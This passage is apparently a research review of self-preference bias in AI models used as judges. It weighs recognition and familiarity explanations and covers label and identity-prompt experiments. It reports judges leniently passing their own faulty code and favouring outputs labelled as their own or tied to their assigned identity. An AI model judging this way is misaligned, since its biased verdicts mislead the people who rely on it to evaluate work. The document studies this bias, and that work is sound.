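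To separate the effects of style and belief, the researchers also swapped the reasons, so that the judge saw its own option with the other model's reason and the other model's option with a reason the judge had written. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option when it came with their own reason, while the two weaker judges stuck more firmly to their own wrong option. Mahbub and Feng attribute the stronger judges' behaviour to self-recognition. But stronger models probably write more convincing reasons, and a preference for convincing reasons would also produce the results seen in both groups. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness.

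Their test on code separates recognition from preference most clearly. Another model rewrote the judges' programs in a different style, and the researchers confirmed that each program still gave the same output. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23 to 55 per cent after the rewriting, but it identified about 14 per cent of the programs as its own both before and after. This is weak evidence, since the percentages imply only about 22 programs, but it suggests that changing the style can change a preference without changing recognition.

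*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports a result that fits the recognition account better. Its judges evaluated selections instead of free text, which removed the stylistic clues to authorship, and they showed no significant self-preference after controls for quality and strictness. The paper suggests that the remaining clues were too weak for a model to recognise. But the judges would also show no self-preference if they had no bias.

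### Changing recognition alone

All these interventions change something besides recognition. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions about pairs of texts, and rewriting changes the text. A cleaner experiment would keep the text and the model's training fixed, vary whether the model takes the text to be its own, and ask the model to rate the text.

Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that makes the model claim or deny having written a text when they add it to or subtract it from the activations for that text. They tested its effect on claims of authorship, but not on ratings of quality. A further experiment could add the direction while the model rates another author's text, and subtract it while the model rates its own. If recognition causes the preference, the other author's text should get a higher rating and the model's own a lower one. If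 models instead claim texts they already like, the authorship answers should change but the ratings should stay the same.

In such a test, the direction might contain a general liking for a text as well as a sense of authorship, so the researchers would have to check that it does not raise ratings of texts that the model still denies writing. A random direction of the same size should have no effect, and the real direction should have no effect when the question is which text is longer. The judge should also be a model that shows some preference for its own text that quality does not explain. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model with the known direction, is a candidate, since Roytburg and colleagues found that it favoured its own worse answers on AlpacaEval by 6.8 points more than other models' worse answers.

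The opposite experiment would change a model's preference and test whether its recognition changes too. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found directions in Llama 3.1 8B that weaken its preference for its own summaries. The best of them reversed 97 per cent of the verdicts in which the model had wrongly preferred its own summary, but the directions also reversed between 47 and 93 per cent of the verdicts in which it had rightly preferred it. They measured only preference. If the model also stopped claiming the summaries as its own, that would suggest it had claimed them because it preferred them.

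## Do models simply prefer text they find predictable?

The familiarity account doesn't require a model to recognise its own text, but it does require a link between the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a text and its verdict on that text. Such a link is plausible because the same weights produce both, but it isn't mathematically necessary. A judge could assign a high probability to every word of answer A and still put a probability of 0.99 on "B". If judges reward predictable text, they must have learned to do so in training.

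### Where the link might come from

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges give lower scores to surprising text because they understand it less well. Training teaches a model to predict the text it sees, so high perplexity probably means that the model has seen little similar text. They offered this explanation after seeing their results and did not test it. They also acknowledge that it fits GPT-4 poorly, because GPT-4 was knowledgeable in most fields and still had the strongest bias.

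Another hypothesis is that an assistant learns both how to write and how to judge answers from the preferred answers in post-training. A model trained on hedged answers with tidy lists would then find such answers predictable and rate them highly, but the predictability would not cause the high ratings. Making a text more predictable in some other way, such as by repeating a phrase, would not raise its score.

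The best evidence that word probabilities can influence ratings comes from reward models, which are language models that developers retrain to score text and then use in post-training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to single words with how common those words are in English. Common words scored higher in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best", in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this. After the researchers adjusted for that, the link appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

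*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma to the probabilities the pretrained models gave to words. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on the two bases with the same amount of data from the same source, so probabilities learned in pretraining can affect a reward model's scores. However, both studies concern the appeal of particular words, not the perplexity of whole answers.

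### Sorting answers by perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues tested the familiarity account on the Chatbot Arena data. For each pair of answers, they computed the difference in the judge's perplexity, given the user's question. They then sorted the pairs into bins by this difference. In each bin, they counted how often the judge chose answer A and how often the human voter did.

Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b all favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did. Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so the researchers concluded that the judges were responding to perplexity and not to authorship. The other two judges, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b,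 did not fit the pattern.

This is the central evidence for the familiarity account, and it comes from very few judges. Of the four that fit the account, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b had shown a clear self-preference. The other two had little self-preference to explain, so every account predicts that they would treat their own text like anyone else's. GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias, is missing because its perplexities were unavailable. The researchers added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as more capable judges, and these also responded to perplexity more than voters did. But the dataset has no human votes on answers by those models, so the researchers could not compare how they judged their own text and other text.

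The comparison with voters also has a weakness, because careless voting can make a good judge look biased. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs. A flawless judge would choose it 70 per cent of the time, but a voter who picks the worse answer a quarter of the time would choose it only 60 per cent of the time. The judge would then seem to overvalue predictable text by 10 percentage points. Careless voting is unlikely to explain the results for Vicuna and Koala, which were weak judges, but it could explain part of the result for the stronger Llama models.

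### A stand-in for GPT-4

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, partly filled the gap by borrowing perplexities from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 rated summaries of 100 news articles, 16 for each article, which experts had already rated. The summaries come from a 2021 dataset, so GPT-4 had written none of them. This is the average perplexity of the summaries that received each rating:

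| Rating | GPT-4, coherence | Experts, coherence | GPT-4, relevance | Experts, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.33 | 6.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.42 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 5.51 | 6.26 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the trend was much steeper for GPT-4. Some of the difference may be because GPT-4 marked more strictly than the experts, at least on factual consistency, so the summaries it scored five may be a more select group.

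GPT-4 also tended to give higher ratings to summaries of articles with lower perplexity. The articles behind summaries that it rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings of 2 and 5, the averages were 7.67 and 7.63. An article on a familiar subject probably leads to a predictable summary, so part of the trend in the table may come from the subject and not the writing. That part would cancel out when a judge compares two summaries of the same article, which is how most studies measure self-preference.

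In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) measured the same tendency as the rank correlation between a text's likelihood and the amount by which a judge's score for it exceeded the human score. A correlation of 0 would indicate no such bias. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.38 on sentences describing structured data and 0.43 on grammar corrections. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.17 and 0.21. GPT-3.5's likelihoods were unavailable, so Ohi and colleagues used those of Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 was therefore overrating text that was predictable to another company's model, and such a bias would favour model-written text in general more than GPT-3.5's own.

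On the structured data, the bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5) than for fluency (0.26). Fluency is close to what likelihood measures, so people's fluency scores probably follow likelihood too, and the judge's scores differ less from theirs. Ohi and colleagues then put eight of the most biased examples in the prompt, with their human scores. On the structured data, Llama 2's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32, and both judges agreed better with people. Ohi and colleagues suggested that likelihood bias might explain self-preference, but left the question to future work.

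### Familiarity against recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested both accounts on the same judges and the same outputs. Twelve models from five families wrote answers and then judged them against yes-or-no criteria. In two of the three benchmarks, a program can check the criteria. LiveCodeBench asks the judge whether code passes a given test, and IFEval has instructions such as "no commas". The third, HealthBench, consists of health conversations, and its reference was the majority verdict of five of the models.

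Their measure starts from the criteria that an answer fails. It divides how often a judge wrongly passes its own answers on such criteria by how often it wrongly passes answers from other families. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient to both. These are four of the judges on LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | Own failures marked as passes | Other families' failures marked as passes | Ratio |
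|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |

The ratio depends heavily on how strict a judge is with other models' code. Llama 4 Maverick's error rate is 20 points higher on its own code and GPT-OSS 120B's is 17 points higher, but GPT-OSS has a much larger ratio. Strong models' mistakes are also harder to spot, which could inflate GPT-5's ratio. Pombal and colleagues tested this by splitting the code into four groups, each containing code that the judges found about equally hard to mark. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups.

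To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, Pombal and colleagues sorted all twelve models' outputs into quarters by how predictable each output was to the judge, and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each quarter. If familiarity were the explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1. In the most predictable quarter it was 1.48 on coding, 1.03 on health and 0.94 on IFEval. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable figures. They take the coding and health figures as evidence against the familiarity account.

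Only the coding figure is much evidence against the familiarity account. The test covered the nine judges with open weights. On HealthBench their ratios average 0.99 before any control for perplexity, so there was no general self-preference for perplexity to explain. On IFEval the same average is 1.11, and the drop to 0.94 after the control is what the familiarity account predicts. On coding the ratio is still 1.48 after the control, but its 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.61. Familiarity could also explain part of this remaining preference. If a judge's own outputs seldom fall outside the most predictable quarter, they probably cluster at its most predictable end, so they would still be more predictable to the judge than the outputs they are compared with. The test also left out GPT-5, which had the strongest bias, just as the earlier test left out GPT-4.

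Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each output, and divided the judges' own outputs by the answer:

| Benchmark | Ratio for outputs the judge claimed | Ratio for outputs the judge did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On coding, judges were lenient with their own faulty code when they identified it as theirs and stricter than usual when they did not. This split is much sharper than the one by perplexity, which supports the recognition account. But a judge may claim a faulty program because it thinks the program is correct, as judges may have done with Mahbub and Feng's multiple-choice answers. Verdicts on other models' faulty code that a judge wrongly claimed would help test this, but the split covers only the judge's own outputs. The figures also pool nine judges. If the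 judges that claim most of their code also have the strongest bias, the split would appear even if recognition had no effect on any single verdict.

Length is another possible explanation. Across all twelve judges, the coding ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues think this is because long outputs are harder to evaluate.

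### How much perplexity leaves unexplained

Perplexity explains more of the preference for text from a judge's own family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges' perplexity was about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on text from other families. Controlling for predictability cut the family preference by 61 per cent. The remainder was statistically significant, but they measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so a fuller measurement might shrink it further. However, predictability may be a proxy for some other feature of a family's style that judges like, so Awuni and colleagues don't describe the reduction as causal.

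Judges also have preferences that perplexity cannot explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of multiple-choice answers in two different languages, and most judges favoured the English one. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, judges were still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

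Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment is also evidence against familiarity as a complete explanation, as is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, which didn't find the predicted bias in its selection task. Perplexity very likely contributes to self-preference, especially where a judge favours its whole model family, but the evidence doesn't support Wataoka and colleagues' view that it is the essence of the bias.

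### Predictable text is often better text

A judge may be right to favour predictable text, because a good language model tends to assign low probability to misspellings, garbled sentences and false statements. For example, it gives "Paris" a much higher probability than "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", so the wrong answer has the higher perplexity. Experts in the study by Stureborg and colleagues also rated predictable summaries a little higher, without seeing any probabilities.

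People prefer more predictable text only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), people's ratings of sentences rose with the sentences' likelihood under a model but fell for the most likely ones, a pattern the paper calls the "likelihood trap". According to *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), good text is about as surprising to a model as text sampled from that model is on average. Much less surprising text is often dull or repetitive. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) cites human ratings that average 3.26 out of 5 for text by people and 2.00 for text from beam search, a generation method that looks for the most probable sequence as a whole.

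The direction can also depend on whether one compares individual texts or whole collections of texts. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes how more probable individual texts can be better, while collections with a higher average probability are worse. Chatbot Arena mixes answers from many models, so a single curve of verdicts against perplexity could combine both patterns.

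### Changing perplexity and nothing else

The clearest test would vary how predictable a text is while keeping its meaning and author the same. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this for search engines in *Perplexity Trap* by having one model, Llama 2 7B, rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, so rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity. Human annotators found that quality varied little between the rewrites. A search model gave higher relevance scores to the more predictable ones, and the correlation between perplexity and relevance was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets. These correlations use averages at each temperature, which hide most of the variation between documents.

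Wang and colleagues then estimated the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores for six search models on the same datasets. They used only the variation in perplexity that came from whether a person or a model had written the document. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases. But the method assumes that authorship affects the relevance score only through perplexity. If a model's rewrite also removes clutter or adds keywords, the estimated effect of perplexity would wrongly include that benefit.

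Their explanation is that learning to rank documents and learning to predict words push a network's weights in similar directions, which they prove for a simplified network. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found evidence against a general link. Before training on examples of relevant documents, search models had no consistent preference for model-written text, and one, Contriever, preferred human text. Training on a standard set of search queries reversed Contriever's preference. Perplexity, measured with the search models, agreed with relevance about as often as chance. If LLM judges are similar, their preference for model-written text may depend more on what post-training rewards than on word probabilities.

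To test this in LLM judges, one could have a different model answer the same questions at several temperatures, then keep only the answers that are equally correct and that people rate equally. The judge would compare a predictable answer with a surprising one and, in a separate prompt, say whether it wrote either. If it prefers the predictable answer but says it wrote neither, familiarity is influencing its choice. Repeating the test with the judge's own answers, using high temperatures to produce the surprising ones, would show whether authorship has any further effect when perplexity is equal.

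Using a single model to write every version matters because mixing rewrites from different systems would make it hard to separate the effects of style and perplexity. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three AI systems rewrote people's personal stories. Perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model, fell by 22.6 per cent for GPT-5.4's versions but only 4.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

People may miss small differences in quality between two versions, so the test also needs a second judge for which the more predictable version is the one the first judge finds surprising. If familiarity drives their preferences, the two judges would prefer different versions, whereas a hidden difference in quality would lead both to prefer the same one. Text from beam search would provide another check because it is highly predictable but people rate it poorly. A judge that rates it higher than people do would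 be rewarding predictability, since quality could not be the reason.

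## What happens when a model is told that a text is its own?

Stating in the prompt who wrote a text is a simpler way to vary authorship while keeping the text fixed. Panickssery and colleagues tried this by swapping the names on news summaries, but those summaries also differed in style and quality, and a name such as "GPT-4" has a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids both problems by having its judges score things they had chosen but not written, under labels that named no model.

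### Judging choices instead of texts

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing one story and repeated this 30 times, for 300 selections in all. The models did not write the stories. Because they all chose from the same sentences, wording and layout can't identify which model made a selection, though taste can. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones named the right model 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing.

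Each model then scored all 300 selections three times without knowing who had made them. It gave marks from 1 to 7 for originality, for coherence, for how far the constraints depend on one another ("dimensionality"), and for whether the story would be worth telling ("tellability"). To separate favouritism from strictness and quality, the researchers fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β × own + judge + selector + selection

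where "own" is 1 if the judge is scoring its own selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms absorb how generous each judge is, how good each model's selections usually are, and how good this particular selection is. If judges favour their own choices, β should be positive.

Across all ten judges, β was +0.18 points, but it fell to +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two hardly distinguished between selections, putting at least 81 per cent of their marks on two neighbouring scores on every scale. Such a judge can look biased without favouring its own work. If it gives almost every selection a 6 and the other judges give its selections low marks, it will mark its own work higher than they do. In the older studies of pairs, judges that guessed looked biased for much the same reason.

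β varied a lot between judges. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let β differ between them, its standard deviation across judges was 0.41 points, and the 95 per cent interval for its average ran from −0.08 to +0.44. So the blind result rules out a strong bias common to all the judges, but some may favour their own selections while others are biased against them.

The researchers also count this result against the familiarity account, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That inference is doubtful because the judge did not write the constraints, and the researchers shuffled their order for every judgement. A judge's own selection therefore need not have a lower perplexity for that judge than any other selection.

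### "Your own selection"

In a second experiment, the judges scored selections again, but the prompt now described each one as either "your own selection" or the choice of "another language model". For each judge, the researchers made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost the same when blind, within 0.25 points overall and within 1 point on each scale. Every selection appeared under both labels, so half of the labels were false.

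The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average under the "own" label. Who had really made it didn't matter: scores averaged about 4.9 under the "own" label and 4.5 under the other, for the judge's own selections and for other models' alike. The gap was widest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) and narrower for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). This is how far each judge's average score moved from its blind score:

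| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
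| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were credited to another model. Six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels. On average, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 and the other label lowered them by 0.28, so about two-thirds of the gap comes from marking down work credited to another model.

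"Another language model" could be any model, including a poor one. A judge that assumes an unnamed model is probably weaker than itself would give it lower marks without any special regard for its own work. A label such as "a leading language model" would have helped to distinguish that assumption from self-preference. The gap itself is also more certain than how much of it comes from raised marks and how much from lowered ones, because the blind prompt did not mention authorship, and adding any sentence about it may change scores.

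Whatever its cause, the label effect is separate from any preference the judges show when blind. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections lower than other models' in the blind test, yet it reacted to the labels more than any other judge. Neither explanation of ordinary self-preference is needed here, because the label names an author, so the judge doesn't have to recognise its own work, and the selection is equally familiar under both labels. The experiment does support the recognition account's claim that a judge's score can change when it takes something to be its own, but it gives no reason to think this happens without a label.

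To test whether the effect extends beyond story constraints, the researchers had the ten models write 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5, a model outside the panel, rewrote in a uniform style. The judges then scored 85 matched pairs from 1 to 10 under the same two kinds of label. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall shift was about a third of the shift for story constraints.

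Simple favouritism should raise every score, so it doesn't easily explain the drop in feasibility. Perhaps judges treat novelty and feasibility as a trade-off, so that a proposal they rate as more novel also seems harder to carry out. The researchers did not test this. They had no human ratings of the selections either, so nobody can say whether the "own" scores were too high or the "other" scores too low.

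### Labels with a brand name

Using real model names gives different results. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best of the three posts for each title, first without labels, then with true labels, then with two arrangements of false labels.

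Without labels, each model picked its own post between 45 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent an even split would give. With true labels, Claude's rate rose to 60 per cent, but Gemini's fell from 45 to 11. When the two names were swapped, Gemini chose its own posts 51 per cent of the time and Claude chose its own only 18 per cent of the time. The models, including Gemini, favoured posts labelled "Claude" over posts labelled "Gemini".

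In one of Saraf and colleagues' false-label arrangements, Gemini gave most of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave most of its votes to posts labelled "ChatGPT". This contradicts their statement that the judges in that arrangement consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. Each of these two models had really written the posts it favoured, so the text may have mattered as well as the label. The votes are also linked, because a judge that avoids the post labelled "Gemini" has to vote for one of the other two.

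Ratings of single qualities (coherence, informativeness and conciseness) changed by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale, whereas shares of the vote changed by up to 50 percentage points. With only ten titles, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern suggests a problem for any experiment that uses real names, including the label swaps of Panickssery and colleagues. A judge that prefers text labelled with its own name may be responding to the name's reputation, and one that disfavours such text, as Gemini did, may not have recognised the name as its own.

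### Telling a model which model it is

Whether a model takes a name as its own can depend on one line of the prompt. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this by accident during the 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries, in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. Most of the experiments used a word-pairing task modelled on psychologists' tests of implicit attitudes in people. The prompt lists eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "smart", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "dumb". After each word, the model has to write one of two names, for instance GPT or Gemini. A score of 100 per cent means that the model gave every pleasant word to its own name and every unpleasant one to its rival, and 50 per cent means that it showed no preference.

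GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored between 87 and 98 per cent on their public websites. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the application programming interface (API), which lets developers send prompts directly to a model. GPT-4o scored 51 per cent against Claude and 53 per cent against Gemini, which indicates no preference.

The difference was probably the system prompt, a set of instructions that the website places before the user's message. GPT-4o's system prompt began with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the API adds no such line. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.0, but on the website it corrected them every time.

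So they added one line to the API prompt: "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." The preference came back. When the line named a rival instead, the preference usually moved to the rival. The table shows how strongly each model favoured its real name, with "Kingo" standing for a model that the researchers had invented:

| Model, and the rival name | Told its true identity | Told that it is the rival |
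|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen | 64.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, Llama | 99.1% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral | 95.8% | 60.6% |
| Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek | 91.3% | 39.3% |

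The Kingo row is the most informative because no training text praises Kingo, so GPT-4o's near-total preference for it can't come from reputation, as a preference for a real brand could. Reputation still matters for names that have one. When the researchers ran the task with the names of chief executives, GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when told that it was ChatGPT. Altman scored 38 per cent in that case, and 9 per cent when the prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini.

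Pairing names with words is very different from making a decision, so Lehr and colleagues also wrote three short scenarios. In one, a job candidate praises one model and calls another overrated. In the other two, a security product or a hospital chatbot runs on one model, and the description criticizes its rival. Each prompt told GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash which model it was, then asked it to rate the candidate or product on seven-point scales.

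A randomly drawn rating of an option tied to the model's assigned identity is higher than a randomly drawn rating of an option tied to the rival 65.6 per cent of the time. The models rated options separately and never chose between two. The average ratings mostly differed by less than a quarter of a point, and the largest difference was about half a point.

The 65.6 per cent also pools true and false identities, and only the true ones resemble ordinary use. The study has twelve results for each, which average about 60 per cent when the models had their true identity and 72 per cent when they had a false one. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out at 50 per cent with its true identity, showing no overall preference, and it rated hospital chatbots that ran on its rivals as slightly safer. The identity line still affected Gemini's ratings, since options tied to Gemini won only 29 per cent of comparisons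 when the line named a rival. The scenarios are better evidence that the identity line changes ratings than that models favour themselves in practice.

### Priming and role-play

The line might work by priming, where merely mentioning a name makes it more attractive, rather than by giving the model an identity. The Kingo test doesn't rule this out, because the prompt that assigned the identity also mentioned Kingo. Lehr and colleagues therefore tested prompts that mention a name but deny the identity, such as "You are not ChatGPT". GPT-4o should then favour GPT if priming is the explanation, but not if identity is.

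In their main text, they report that the denial often strengthened the preference for the other model. The detailed results depend on the wording. Some prompts added that the model was a different "prominent" or "major" language model, while others only denied the identity:

| Wording | GPT-4o's preference for GPT: "not ChatGPT" / "not Gemini" | Gemini's preference for Gemini: "not Gemini" / "not ChatGPT" |
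|---|---|---|
| Adds "a different prominent" model | 41.8% / 77.1% | 80.8% / 84.5% |
| Adds "a major LLM from a different family" | 44.4% / 81.6% | 77.1% / 87.0% |
| Denial only | 50.4% / 37.8% | 87.0% / 71.1% |

If identity drives the preference, the first figure in each cell should be lower than the second. This holds in the top two rows, though the small difference for Gemini in the first row could be chance. In the bottom row the first figure is higher, so both models favoured their own name more when the prompt had mentioned it than when the prompt had mentioned the rival, as priming predicts. The prompts whose results support the identity explanation also told the model something about what it was, and because there were only two names to choose from, "a different prominent model" almost names the other one.

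Priming seems to have a small effect, at least on GPT-4o. The bare denial moved its preference by 13 points, while telling it that it was ChatGPT or Gemini moved it by 94. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the shifts were 16 and 43 points, so priming could account for a larger share. Lehr and colleagues accept that both priming and identity may play a part, although they call the evidence for identity decisive.

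It is harder to dismiss the objection that "You are ChatGPT" asks the model to play a character, which would naturally speak well of itself. Lehr and colleagues responded by adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". They argue that a model only playing an assigned role should then play a neutral one. Gemini's preference barely changed, from 98.9 to 98.7 per cent, and GPT-4o's fell only from 94.3 to 83.5 per cent, although it also refused the task more often. In the scenarios that used Claude as the rival, options tied to the assigned identity won 64.9 per cent of comparisons with the instruction and 66.1 per cent without it.

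This shows that the bias is persistent, but it could still be role-play, because a model told to play ChatGPT fairly is still playing ChatGPT. Models also fail to follow neutrality instructions when identity plays no part, as with the judges that kept favouring one answer position after the prompt had warned them about order.

Their other reply was to drop the names and the system prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini had to pair the pleasant and unpleasant words with "I", "me" and "myself" or with "they", "not me" and "other". With no identity assigned, GPT-4o scored 99.9 per cent in favour of "me" and Gemini 78 per cent. Lehr and colleagues conclude that models start with an association between "me" and "good", which attaches to whatever name they receive. That would explain Kingo. But people write about themselves more kindly than about others, and "not me" is a negative phrase, so the words could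 have this association without referring to the model. The researchers suggest that the association may come from pretraining.

G.'s experiment with the pirate suggested that a model's ordinary assistant manner is itself a character that post-training has shaped, so it isn't clear that role-play and real self-preference are distinct in a language model. Either way, a line about identity changes the model's verdicts, which is what matters in practice to someone using it as a judge.

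It is unclear how far these findings carry over to self-preference in judges, because no model in these experiments judged a text that it had written. Most of the experiments concern names, and the rest concern companies, executives and products. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also useful to the researchers because they were easily confused about their own identity. By contrast, four models trained to reason step by step, including Claude Sonnet 4, named the right model family in 314 of 320 answers through the API, without a system prompt. A newer judge may therefore have a sense of its own name even in a test that its designers consider free of identity cues, though the name can only affect the verdict if the prompt contains something the judge can connect it to.

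### Showing a model its own earlier answer

A model can also learn that a text is its own from the conversation, when its earlier reply is still visible. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this to study choice-supportive bias, the tendency to grow more confident in an option because one has already chosen it. It is difficult to measure people's confidence in a choice without leaving them with a memory of it, but the researchers could delete a language model's answer.

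Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. A second message gave Gemma an answer and an accuracy rating from another language model, which the researchers had invented, and Gemma then gave a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was missing, and the invented model's stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

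Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when it couldn't. It changed a visible answer only after contradictory advice, which led it to switch 39 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

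Sticking to an answer isn't always a mistake, and the hidden condition is a poor model of good judgement. Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent confident in option B, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy picks A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is right is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so Gemma should keep B. With its answer hidden, it usually switched after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 0.96. Gemma was far too easily swayed, and a visible answer partly made up for that. After contradictory advice, its final confidence was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. The clearest error is in the condition without advice, where a visible answer made Gemma overconfident by 0.21 and a hidden one left it almost exactly right.

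Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same bias, changing their minds less often when their first answer was visible than when it was hidden, by 16.7 and 15.3 percentage points respectively. The bias was weaker in GPT-4o when the advice contradicted its answer, which it then changed 84 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 88 per cent when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the bias. One was that the model might just be copying its earlier answer. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even one of two numbers, and replaced its answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answer. The other was that text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model could not rely on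 stored knowledge, and the bias was about as large as before.

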